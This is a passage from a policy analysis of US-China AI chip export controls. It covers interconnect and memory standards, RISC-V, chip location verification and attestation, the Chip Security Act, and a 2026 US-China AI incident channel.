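"Scale-up" links let a group of chips read each other's memory, while "scale-out" networks connect many such groups. Scale-out networks mostly use InfiniBand or Ethernet, so customers have long been able to combine equipment from different makers, but scale-up links are much less open.

Nvidia owns NVLink, the most widely used scale-up link, and now lets selected partners connect their own processors to it through a programme called NVLink Fusion. It has announced such an arrangement with the South Korean chipmaker Rebellions and the operator SK Telecom. Each partner needs Nvidia's agreement, and a Chinese designer of advanced AI chips would probably also need a US licence.

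Nvidia's competitors set up the UALink Consortium in October 2024 to write a common alternative. Its 12-company board included AMD, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Alibaba, so a large Chinese company helped to govern a mostly American standard while the chip controls were in force. In *Innovating AI Infrastructures with UALink*, an interview published by the consortium, Vincent Kong of Alibaba Cloud gave commercial reasons for joining. Alibaba wanted a cloud company's needs to shape the specification, and expected simpler links to save chip area and power.

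A member's influence over the UALink specification depends on how much it pays. According to the UALink Consortium's *Join Us* page, a company can join the working groups and see unfinished specifications for $15,000 a year, plus $10,000 in the first year. It can implement the finished specifications for $3,000 a year, plus a $2,000 sign-up fee. The page lists no nationality requirement. According to StorageNewsletter, anyone can download the finished specifications, so the exemption for standards work probably covers much of the drafting.

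UALink's first version can connect up to 1,024 AI chips, but the technology has been slow to reach the market. *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects* forecast that chips would not be available in meaningful volume until late 2026, with commercial products in 2027. The UALink consortium has not yet introduced its planned tests of whether products from different makers work together.

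UALink's prospects worsened on 4 December 2026. Shilov (2026), in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*, reported that the chip company Marvell would concentrate on Ethernet-based links, including a version that carries UALink traffic over Ethernet. Large UALink groups need switches to direct traffic between chips, so losing a supplier is a setback. Marvell's chief executive told investors that "Ethernet always wins", a commercial judgement in which export controls had no obvious part.

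The Ultra Ethernet Consortium is adapting Ethernet for AI, mainly for scale-out networks. Its *Membership* invites applications from any legally incorporated organisation, subject to the policies of its host, the Linux Foundation. Fees are $5,000 or $20,000 a year on top of Linux Foundation membership. Members can test their products together at events.

Huawei has its own link, UnifiedBus, which connects the 384 Ascend chips in its CloudMatrix384 system. Huawei especially needs good links because its chips are slower than Nvidia's. An Ascend 910C performs about 750 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, a third of what Nvidia's B200 can do, so matching 72 B200s takes about 216 Ascends. Export controls on chipmaking equipment help keep Huawei's chips slow, which makes connecting many of them more valuable. In September 2025, Huawei published the specification for UnifiedBus 2.0 and invited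 other companies to use it.

| Specification | Who controls it | Who may take part | Can products from different makers mix? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVLink | Nvidia | Partners that Nvidia accepts | Only Nvidia's and its partners' |
| UALink | A consortium with Alibaba on its board | Companies that pay and sign its agreement | That is the aim, but compliance tests are still to come |
| Ultra Ethernet | A consortium under the Linux Foundation | Any incorporated organisation may apply | Yes, if they follow the specification |
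| UnifiedBus | Huawei | Others may build to the published specification | Possible on paper, but mostly Huawei products so far |

China Mobile and Tencent have backed separate link projects, OISA and ETH-X, while Alibaba has designed its system to work with UALink, so these specifications do not divide neatly into American and Chinese camps. Nvidia developed NVLink years before the chip controls and would have had commercial reasons to keep it private even without them. The controls strengthened Huawei's reasons to build an alternative and Chinese customers' reasons to buy it.

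Engineers also reuse methods across systems that cannot share a link. DeepSeek generates answers on groups of 144 H800s, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) uses that arrangement as a reference for running the same models on Huawei's hardware. Zhao and colleagues list UALink, Ultra Ethernet and UnifiedBus together as promising developments. They mainly want chips to use one method for traffic within and between servers, whoever writes the specification.

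### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips also need a fast connection to their own memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor, with far more connections than ordinary memory. JEDEC, an American standards body for the chip industry, publishes the common specification. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data connections, each of which carries 6.4 gigabits a second:

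1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 819 gigabytes a second

SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. Because they follow a shared specification, a chip designer can buy from more than one of them, although each supplier's memory has to pass months of testing with the processor.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, with compliance due by 31 December. It argued that advanced AI models need the capacity and speed of this memory. The rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack with a bandwidth of 819 gigabytes per second and an area of about 121 square millimetres reaches 6.8, so it would have to run at less than a third of its speed to fall outside the rule. The limit applies whether or not the memory follows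 the JEDEC specification. The restrictions also apply to Korean manufacturers through the foreign direct product rule.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) already packaged with a processor comes under the rules for AI chips, not those for memory sold separately. Chinese companies could therefore still receive HBM inside an H20 when they could no longer buy it separately for a domestic chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also set a bandwidth limit for packaged memory in January 2026, but the H200, at 4,800 gigabytes a second, is well within it.

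The December 2024 rule restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself but not the published JEDEC specification, so a Chinese manufacturer can build memory to that specification if it masters production. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, has been developing HBM3. In September 2025, Huawei announced two types of its own HBM for the Ascend 950 generation, with speeds of 1,600 and 4,000 gigabytes a second. It is unclear how closely they follow the JEDEC interface.

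Even a complete break with JEDEC would matter less to software developers than a new number format or programming system, because a PyTorch program does not depend on how the memory inside the chip's package is wired. The burden would fall on chip designers, since a processor built only for Huawei's memory could not switch to Samsung's if the controls loosened. Chinese designers who hope to buy Korean memory again therefore have a good reason to keep the common interface.

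### RISC-V and the call for a ban

An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor can execute, such as "add these two numbers", and the pattern of bits that represents each one. A chip design is the arrangement of circuits that carries out those commands. ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024), a second article with that title, gives the example of Intel's Pentium and AMD's Athlon, which had nearly identical instruction sets but radically different circuits.

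Anyone can use RISC-V, an instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley, without a licence fee. Companies can add their own instructions to its base of 47, while the older x86 and Arm sets have more than 1,000. AI hardware mostly uses RISC-V in the general-purpose processors that manage the work around an accelerator. Alibaba, for example, announced a RISC-V processor for cloud computing and AI agents in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026).

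US rules already distinguish between an instruction set and a chip design. The export regulations do not cover the RISC-V specification because it is public. But CSET explains that a Chinese company that designs a restricted AI chip with American software needs a US licence to send the design file to a factory abroad. This applies whichever instruction set the chip uses.

RISC-V's governing organisation completed its move from the United States to Switzerland in 2020. ITIF attributes the move to fears that having Huawei and other Chinese companies as members might breach US sanctions. Being based in Switzerland makes the organisation less exposed to American law, but it protects the American engineers who take part much less, because US export regulations still apply to what they disclose.

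In October 2023, Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that China was abusing RISC-V to get around American dominance of the intellectual property behind chip design. The next month, members of the House select committee on China asked the Commerce Secretary to use export rules to stop American companies from participating in RISC-V. They also asked how the government would prevent China from dominating the technology and using that position against the United States.

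That concern is partly justified. Companies need a license from the owners of x86 or Arm to use their technology, so governments can press those owners to refuse a Chinese customer. Nobody can withdraw RISC-V in the same way, and ITIF itself says that China supports it to become less dependent on products and standards the United States could cut off. American companies also improve the shared compilers and other tools, which Chinese chipmakers can then use. But a ban on American participation would deprive China only of future American contributions, since the specification is already public. The United States would also lose influence over a standard whose organization had about 3,950 members in 70 countries.

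ITIF argues that a ban would probably split RISC-V into an American version and one for everybody else. American chipmakers would have to design for two standards, and toolmakers would prioritize the larger international market. The US government would suffer too, since NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, use RISC-V.

The split is plausible but not inevitable. American companies barred from the meetings could still build chips to the international specification, just as many companies already follow standards they didn't help write. A separate American version would appear only if someone decided to write and maintain it. ITIF also suggests a different outcome, in which companies might have to fall back on x86 or Arm.

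Custom instructions can make RISC-V chips incompatible with each other even without a ban. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head built processors around a draft of the RISC-V vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, before the committee had finished the standard. The final version was different, so software written for it does not run on those chips without changes. Companies from any country could cause similar problems by adding their own instructions for AI calculations.

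ITIF reported in 2024 that American industry experts were unimpressed by Chinese RISC-V chips and thought China was only a few years into work that usually takes more than a decade. Alibaba's 2026 processor shows that Chinese companies are at least aiming to make chips for demanding cloud work. How well they succeed will depend partly on access to advanced factories, which export controls already restrict.

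Members of Congress did not get the ban they had asked for. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, according to Reuters, and in July BIS widened the exemption for standards work. That exemption probably covers most discussion of RISC-V specifications, because RISC-V International publishes them. None of BIS's main chip rules since then singles out RISC-V, so American companies appear free to keep working on it with Chinese ones. Any AI chip they build with it is subject to the same performance limits as one based on x86 or Arm.

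## Security requirements attached to chip exports, and distrust of the chips

A buyer can read the whole RISC-V specification and still not know what a particular chip will do. That uncertainty matters more when the chip comes from a rival country, and American export policy has added to it. BIS used to decide mainly whether a sale could go ahead. Since 2025 it has also set conditions on who guards the chips, who tests them and who may use them remotely, and Congress is close to requiring checks on their location. Exporters and data centres must follow these conditions much as they would a security standard, although no standards body wrote them. Chinese officials have cited the proposals to track the chips as a reason to distrust American chips.

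### Security conditions in three export rules

The January 2025 framework, which BIS later declined to enforce, offered approved data-centre operators abroad a general authorisation to receive advanced chips. It required them to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. The cybersecurity obligations built on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services. Operators with an authorisation for one country also had to be able to show that the chips had not left it. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named timed location checks as one way to do this. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that the scheme would let the US government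 see more of what happened in foreign data centres and push their operators away from Chinese customers.

The January 2026 rule for the H200 places most of the compliance work on the exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the exporter to describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for checking customers, and to list every intended cloud user from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that military users and listed companies will get no remote access. It must also verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. BIS does not explain in the rule how the restriction on weights applies to models that anyone can download, such as those that DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers release.

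An independent laboratory then tests a sample from each shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The laboratory confirms that the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed do not exceed what the exporter declared. These measurements address whether the chip is too powerful to export. Nobody has to check for hidden functions, which a worried Chinese buyer would want tested.

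The easier licensing policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through American territory first. The law firm Baker McKenzie connects this to a 25 per cent duty on such chips in transit, which President Trump imposed on the same day. The detour lets the government collect the duty and the laboratory test the chips. It also gives suspicious buyers another reason for distrust, because someone could tamper with the hardware along the way, though there is no public evidence that anyone has.

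The November 2026 rule makes more companies responsible for checking customers. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must all "perform robust due diligence on their customers", in a passage that Johnson quotes, and look for direct or indirect ownership from arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several linked sites to consider separating the computing that serves customers with such owners from the rest. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not controlled.

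| Rule | Who has to act | Main security duties | Whose standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 (never enforced) | Approved data-centre operators | Meet a security baseline and show that chips have not moved | US government cloud baseline |
| January 2026 | Exporter | Report on the buyer's security and list its remote users | BIS's own criteria |
| January 2026 | Buyer | Screen customers and block prohibited ones | BIS's own criteria |
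| January 2026 | American laboratory | Test samples before export | BIS's own criteria |
| November 2026 | Exporters, chip factories and data centres | Trace who owns their customers | BIS's own criteria |

The January 2026 rule does not rely on the international standards for the competence of testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025) or information security management (ISO/IEC 27001). An accredited laboratory in Singapore therefore does not qualify, while an American one without accreditation might. "Rigorous" customer checks also have no fixed meaning, so two exporters could submit quite different procedures and both believe they had complied. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November rule was the work of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not a standards agency.

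### How a timed signal limits where a chip can be

All these duties depend on people telling the truth about where the chips end up. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* stresses that BIS has few inspectors to look for smuggled chips.

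Location verification would let the chip supply some of the evidence itself. The most promising version uses trusted servers at known places, often called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends the answer back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

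maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × speed of the signal

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 4 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 4 × 200 = 800 km. The chip is therefore not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. An answer from there would take almost 20 milliseconds over fibre, and 13 even over a radio or laser link through the air, where signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond. The chip might be in Kuala Lumpur, about 315 km away, but the measurement does not prove that, and narrowing the area would require a second landmark.

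Most errors make the chip seem further away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 20 milliseconds, the exchange in the example would last 28 milliseconds, and the limit would grow to 2,800 km, which is far enough to include Hainan. The landmark could subtract a standard allowance for signing, but then a smuggler who found a way to sign 5 milliseconds faster than the allowance could hide 500 km of distance.

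Smugglers cannot defeat the method by relaying messages through a computer in Singapore, because the signal still has to reach the real chip and return. To fake the location, they would have to extract the chip's secret key and install it in another machine, take over a landmark, or misreport where the landmark is. They could also disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding is a reason to investigate but does not prove smuggling, since data centres also lose connections and retire hardware for ordinary reasons.

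Location is also hard to verify near borders. Hanoi is roughly 130 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's response within about 1.3 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China, and ordinary network delays can easily push the response past that limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington research institute IAPS, says timing is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export enforcement and much harder to fake.

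Researchers at CSET compared five approaches: on-site, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of location signal. Tavenner reports that only on-site inspections and timed location signals were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The result is strong for a simulation, but it depends on assumptions about smugglers, whose numbers nobody knows, and the researchers acknowledge serious limitations in the timing method.

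Checking a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's cloud or a middleman with Chinese ties. The November 2026 rule on remote use depends on that difference, so location checks could help enforce the older limits on shipments but not the new rule.

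### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga (2026) then proposed another version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the annual defence bill.

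Under Huizenga's June text, the Commerce Secretary would have 210 days after enactment to recommend "chip security mechanisms" to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final. After that, any covered AI chip going abroad would need a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it. Options include timed signals, regular on-site audits, and periodic statements from a reliable American-run operator that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could vary the requirement by region and company, and keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. It could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily, but it would first have to show Congress detailed figures.

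The bill's deadlines have slipped as it has advanced. The original version required the first mechanisms within 180 days (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a data centre could move chips before inspectors arrived. The March text required companies to report chips that failed a check, while the June text only lets Commerce require such reports.

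The chip bill was near passage in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the defence bill. *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the defence bill contained language from the chip bill. Congress still had to pass the package, and the wording may differ from Huizenga's.

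The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the remark.

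Nvidia's behaviour since then supports Foster's account. On 30 November it said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal says can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia had launched the software a year earlier to monitor performance. If Commerce accepts it as a security mechanism, the first widely used method of tracking AI chips will be a de facto standard controlled by one company, much like CUDA.

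### China's response to the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts considered Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology mature. It demanded documents but published no technical evidence. About two weeks earlier, the US government had said it would license the H20 again.

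Nvidia denied the allegation the same day, saying its chips had no backdoor that would give anyone remote access or control. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, also rejected the allegation and opposed the American proposals to build such functions into chips. The post's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", also appears in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group.

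A week later Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a reprint of that story, says that investigators used them only on selected shipments at high risk of diversion. The trackers showed that hidden tracking did happen, but they were not part of the chips, so they do not support the allegation about the H20.

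The Chinese government then moved from questions to purchase limits, mostly through guidance it did not publish:

| Date | Reported step | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | Officials urge companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work | Bloomberg |
| September 2025 | The internet regulator tells large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China | Financial Times |
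| November 2025 | New data centres with state funding must use domestic AI chips | Reuters |
| January 2026 | Customs officers hear that the H200 may not enter, but officials approve a first batch before the end of the month | Reuters |

According to Faisal, by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It had still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

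The regulator had a real basis for its concern about tracking, because the Chip Security Act was already before Congress when the regulator summoned Nvidia. The later limits are harder to explain by security alone. They spread from one chip under suspicion to another with no published allegation against it, and then to foreign AI chips in general, including those of companies the regulator had never accused. A government that wanted to build up its own chipmakers would have imposed much the same limits. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found no sign in February 2026 that H200 sales were changing China's drive for domestic AI hardware.

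### Whether a location check makes a chip less secure

Reber's best argument was that people other than those who asked for a deliberate weakness can exploit it. He cited the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government proposed in 1993, with officials holding copies of the keys. A researcher found a flaw in it the following year, and the scheme collapsed. A control function in AI chips would give criminals and foreign spies a valuable target, and one flaw could affect every data centre that used the same chip model.

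Supporters of the Act answer that a timed check is nothing like this, because it measures roughly how far away the chip is but cannot read the user's data or stop a calculation. Many data-centre chips can already sign messages for other purposes, and Huizenga's text would not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. The supporters are probably right on the narrow technical question. Nvidia already signs the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls its chips, and a malicious firmware update could do far more harm than a location reply.

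Huizenga's text of the bill does not ban backdoors or kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The text says only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which stops a chip working outside a permitted area. The next clauses preserve BIS's other powers, and a later review must examine ways to prevent the "unauthorized use" of exported chips.

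Chinese buyers therefore have more reason to worry about controls that may be added later than about the timed signal. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes mature methods that can restrict where a chip runs as well as show where it went. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews academic designs that go further. One would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to disable essential circuits once a licensed allowance of computing ran out. At under 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would together take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari also finds that no working prototype of on-chip metering exists and cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years. This counts against the claim that the H20 of 2025 contained a mature metering system, but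 Chinese officials can read the same proposals and may expect such systems in later chips.

Distrust of the chips could extend beyond China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve trust in American technology worldwide. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, warns American allies against relying for their security on AI systems they do not control, because Washington's policy keeps changing. An operator in Malaysia or Brazil may accept a timed check today and still wonder what requirements the next administration will add.

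### Attestation and the root of trust

A location check works only if the landmark can verify that the reply came from a particular genuine chip and not from some other computer. It does this through attestation, a signed statement from the chip that proves what it is and what software it is running.

The maker of a chip such as the H100 stores a secret key inside it at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the chip starts, a small piece of fixed code computes fingerprints of the firmware before the firmware runs. To verify the chip, a customer or cloud user sends it a random number, which the chip signs together with the fingerprints. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The user then checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those the maker has published for approved firmware.

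A successful check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has replaced its firmware with an unapproved version. This is useful, for example, to a bank that rents chips from a cloud company it does not fully trust. The check does not show that the approved firmware is harmless or that the chip contains no secret circuit.

A chip's signed statement is only as trustworthy as the secret key and the fixed code that takes the first fingerprint, together known as the root of trust. No lower layer can check them, so the buyer has to trust whoever made them. For an Nvidia chip, that is Nvidia, a company under American law. A Chinese ministry that fears the US government has pressed Nvidia into adding a backdoor can take no reassurance from Nvidia's signature on the firmware. An American agency would have the same problem with a signed statement from a Huawei chip.

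Open designs could narrow this gap. Ansari mentions OpenTitan and Caliptra, two root-of-trust designs whose plans anyone can inspect, as candidates for the security processor in future AI chips. A Chinese laboratory could study the plans for hidden functions and write its own tests. It would still have to verify that the factory followed the plans, which means destroying sample chips and examining them under a microscope. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist a determined state that possesses it.

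Many makers already share some standards for attestation. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, specifies a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has published a general architecture for remote attestation. These let equipment from different companies exchange signed evidence, but each buyer must still decide whose signatures to trust.

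### Two families of security standards

China and the United States made different decisions about security technology long before the chip controls. China restricted foreign encryption products in 1999. In 2003 it tried to make its own security protocol, WAPI, compulsory for wireless networks. It postponed the plan in 2004 after American objections, and ISO rejected the protocol in 2006. Chinese agencies also developed their own security chip and encryption methods in the 2000s.

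| Purpose | Common international choice | Chinese counterpart | When the difference arose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security chip | Trusted Platform Module | Trusted Cryptography Module | By 2007 |
| Encrypting data | AES | SM4 | By 2006 |
| Fingerprinting data | SHA-2 | SM3 | By 2010 |
| Digital signatures | RSA and ECDSA | SM2 | By 2010 |
| Evaluating security products | Common Criteria, with mutual recognition of certificates | Nearly the same criteria, but no mutual recognition | By the 2000s |
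| Resisting quantum computers | US standards of 2024 | Separate programme, opened in 2025 | After the chip controls |

Only the last of these came after the 2022 controls, and the controls may have had little to do with it, since a Chinese cryptography society had already run its own contest for quantum-resistant methods in 2018 and 2019. Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks better explain much of China's caution, because they strengthened suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in an American standard for generating random numbers.

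The technical differences are smaller than they appear in the table. ISO and IEC have added SM2, SM3 and SM4 to international standards, alongside the American methods. The current version of the Trusted Platform Module also supports them, so a company can build one security chip for both markets. The approval rules are harder to reconcile. US federal agencies must use encryption modules tested against American rules, which do not accept the Chinese methods. Chinese operators of critical systems must use products that Chinese bodies have approved. A company selling to both has to support both sets of methods, pay for two evaluations and show its design to examiners in each country.

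This division predates the export controls, but they have probably made it matter more. Before 2022 it mainly affected network equipment, bank cards and government computers. The H20 dispute extended it to AI chips. A Chinese buyer who chooses a Huawei Ascend chip because of security worries gets a different root of trust as well as a different programming system, and software that checks Nvidia's signatures will need separate code to check Huawei's.

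### Whether vulnerability reports still cross

The United States and China use some of the same software and hardware, so a flaw that one side discovers can put the other at risk. American export rules allow people to report flaws in several ways, such as by publishing them. The standards exemption probably also covers flaws connected with a standard. When Huawei's temporary licence lapsed in August 2020, BIS amended the company's Entity List entry to include a narrow permission to disclose flaws in Huawei's existing networks and equipment. Other listed chipmakers' entries have no such permission, so an engineer who finds a flaw in one of their products may need to ask a lawyer before writing to the company privately.

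China's own rules are a greater obstacle. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers may not give unpublished details of flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the maker of the product. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore tell Nvidia about a flaw in an Nvidia driver but can't privately warn an American cloud company that uses the driver.

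In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, logging software used across the internet, and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the program. The foundation fixed the flaw, but China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

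Western companies worry that Chinese agencies could use such reports before a fix is ready. In August 2025, after hackers exploited flaws in its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese security firms sample attack code in advance and now sends them a written description when the fix comes out. Chinese researchers still appear in Microsoft's public credits for finding flaws, so the two sides continue to exchange information about them. Nobody publishes comparable figures for AI chips. Neither the 2021 Chinese rule nor Microsoft's decision was a response to the chip controls.

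## Government cooperation on AI security and the checking of agreements

Researchers and companies handle most warnings about software flaws, but in September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up their own channel for serious incidents involving AI models. Because they agreed to this during a dispute over chips, the channel is a useful test of the common claim that export controls rule out cooperation on AI risk.

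Governments can cooperate by exchanging warnings, running shared tests or inspecting each other's data centres. Export controls have done little visible harm to talks, but they could complicate shared testing. They would matter most if the two governments ever agreed to limit how much computing goes into training a model, because checking compliance would require counting chips.

### From Geneva to Beijing

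Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Chinese side seemed serious about wanting an emergency line, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), and the two leaders approved talks between officials. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though both governments called it constructive. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions, including the controls on AI chips.

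There are two accounts of what went wrong at the 2024 meeting between the US and China on AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Four people who attended emphasized that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The accounts are compatible, because officials who think a danger is theoretical will use a meeting about it to raise something they care about more, which in this case was the chip controls.

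Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls were then at their strictest, and BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory about two weeks later. Neither government had to concede much, since neither had proposed letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but the controls did not prevent the agreement.

Official contact on AI risk then lapsed for more than a year. Geopolitechs describes the new Trump administration as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and says that negotiations centred on chips and computing power. Experts outside government kept meeting. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that more than 30 people gathered in Dubai in November 2025 to discuss how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". Such discussions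 don't require sharing chip designs or unpublished software, so export law hardly restricts them.

President Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, Xinhua reported, citing the Chinese foreign ministry, in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By then the United States had eased some controls, most visibly on Nvidia's H200, but kept strict limits on the best chips, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. In September, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody had signed anything and that the licensed chips were not moving either.

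### The incident channel and the November chip rule

The next official talks on AI were part of a trade negotiation. In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in AI talks planned for September. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade, and their teams also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The same people were therefore bargaining over both tariffs and AI risk, which makes it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other.

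Xi came to Washington a few days later. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the leaders' meetings ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. On 26 September both governments confirmed in separate statements that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI (quoted in IANS, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

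Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, no public statement had covered the channel's staffing or the procedure after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed alert threshold, each government decides for itself which incidents count as serious, and it has good reason not to count embarrassing ones.

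A warning would describe what a model did, which systems it reached and how to stop it. It would rarely need to include chip design details, so the controls create few legal obstacles to sharing it. But they may discourage some reports. A Chinese company running a model on smuggled Nvidia chips could not describe an incident in detail without risking its chip supply, and a data centre in Malaysia with an undisclosed Chinese customer would have the same problem.

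BIS announced its rule on remote access on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

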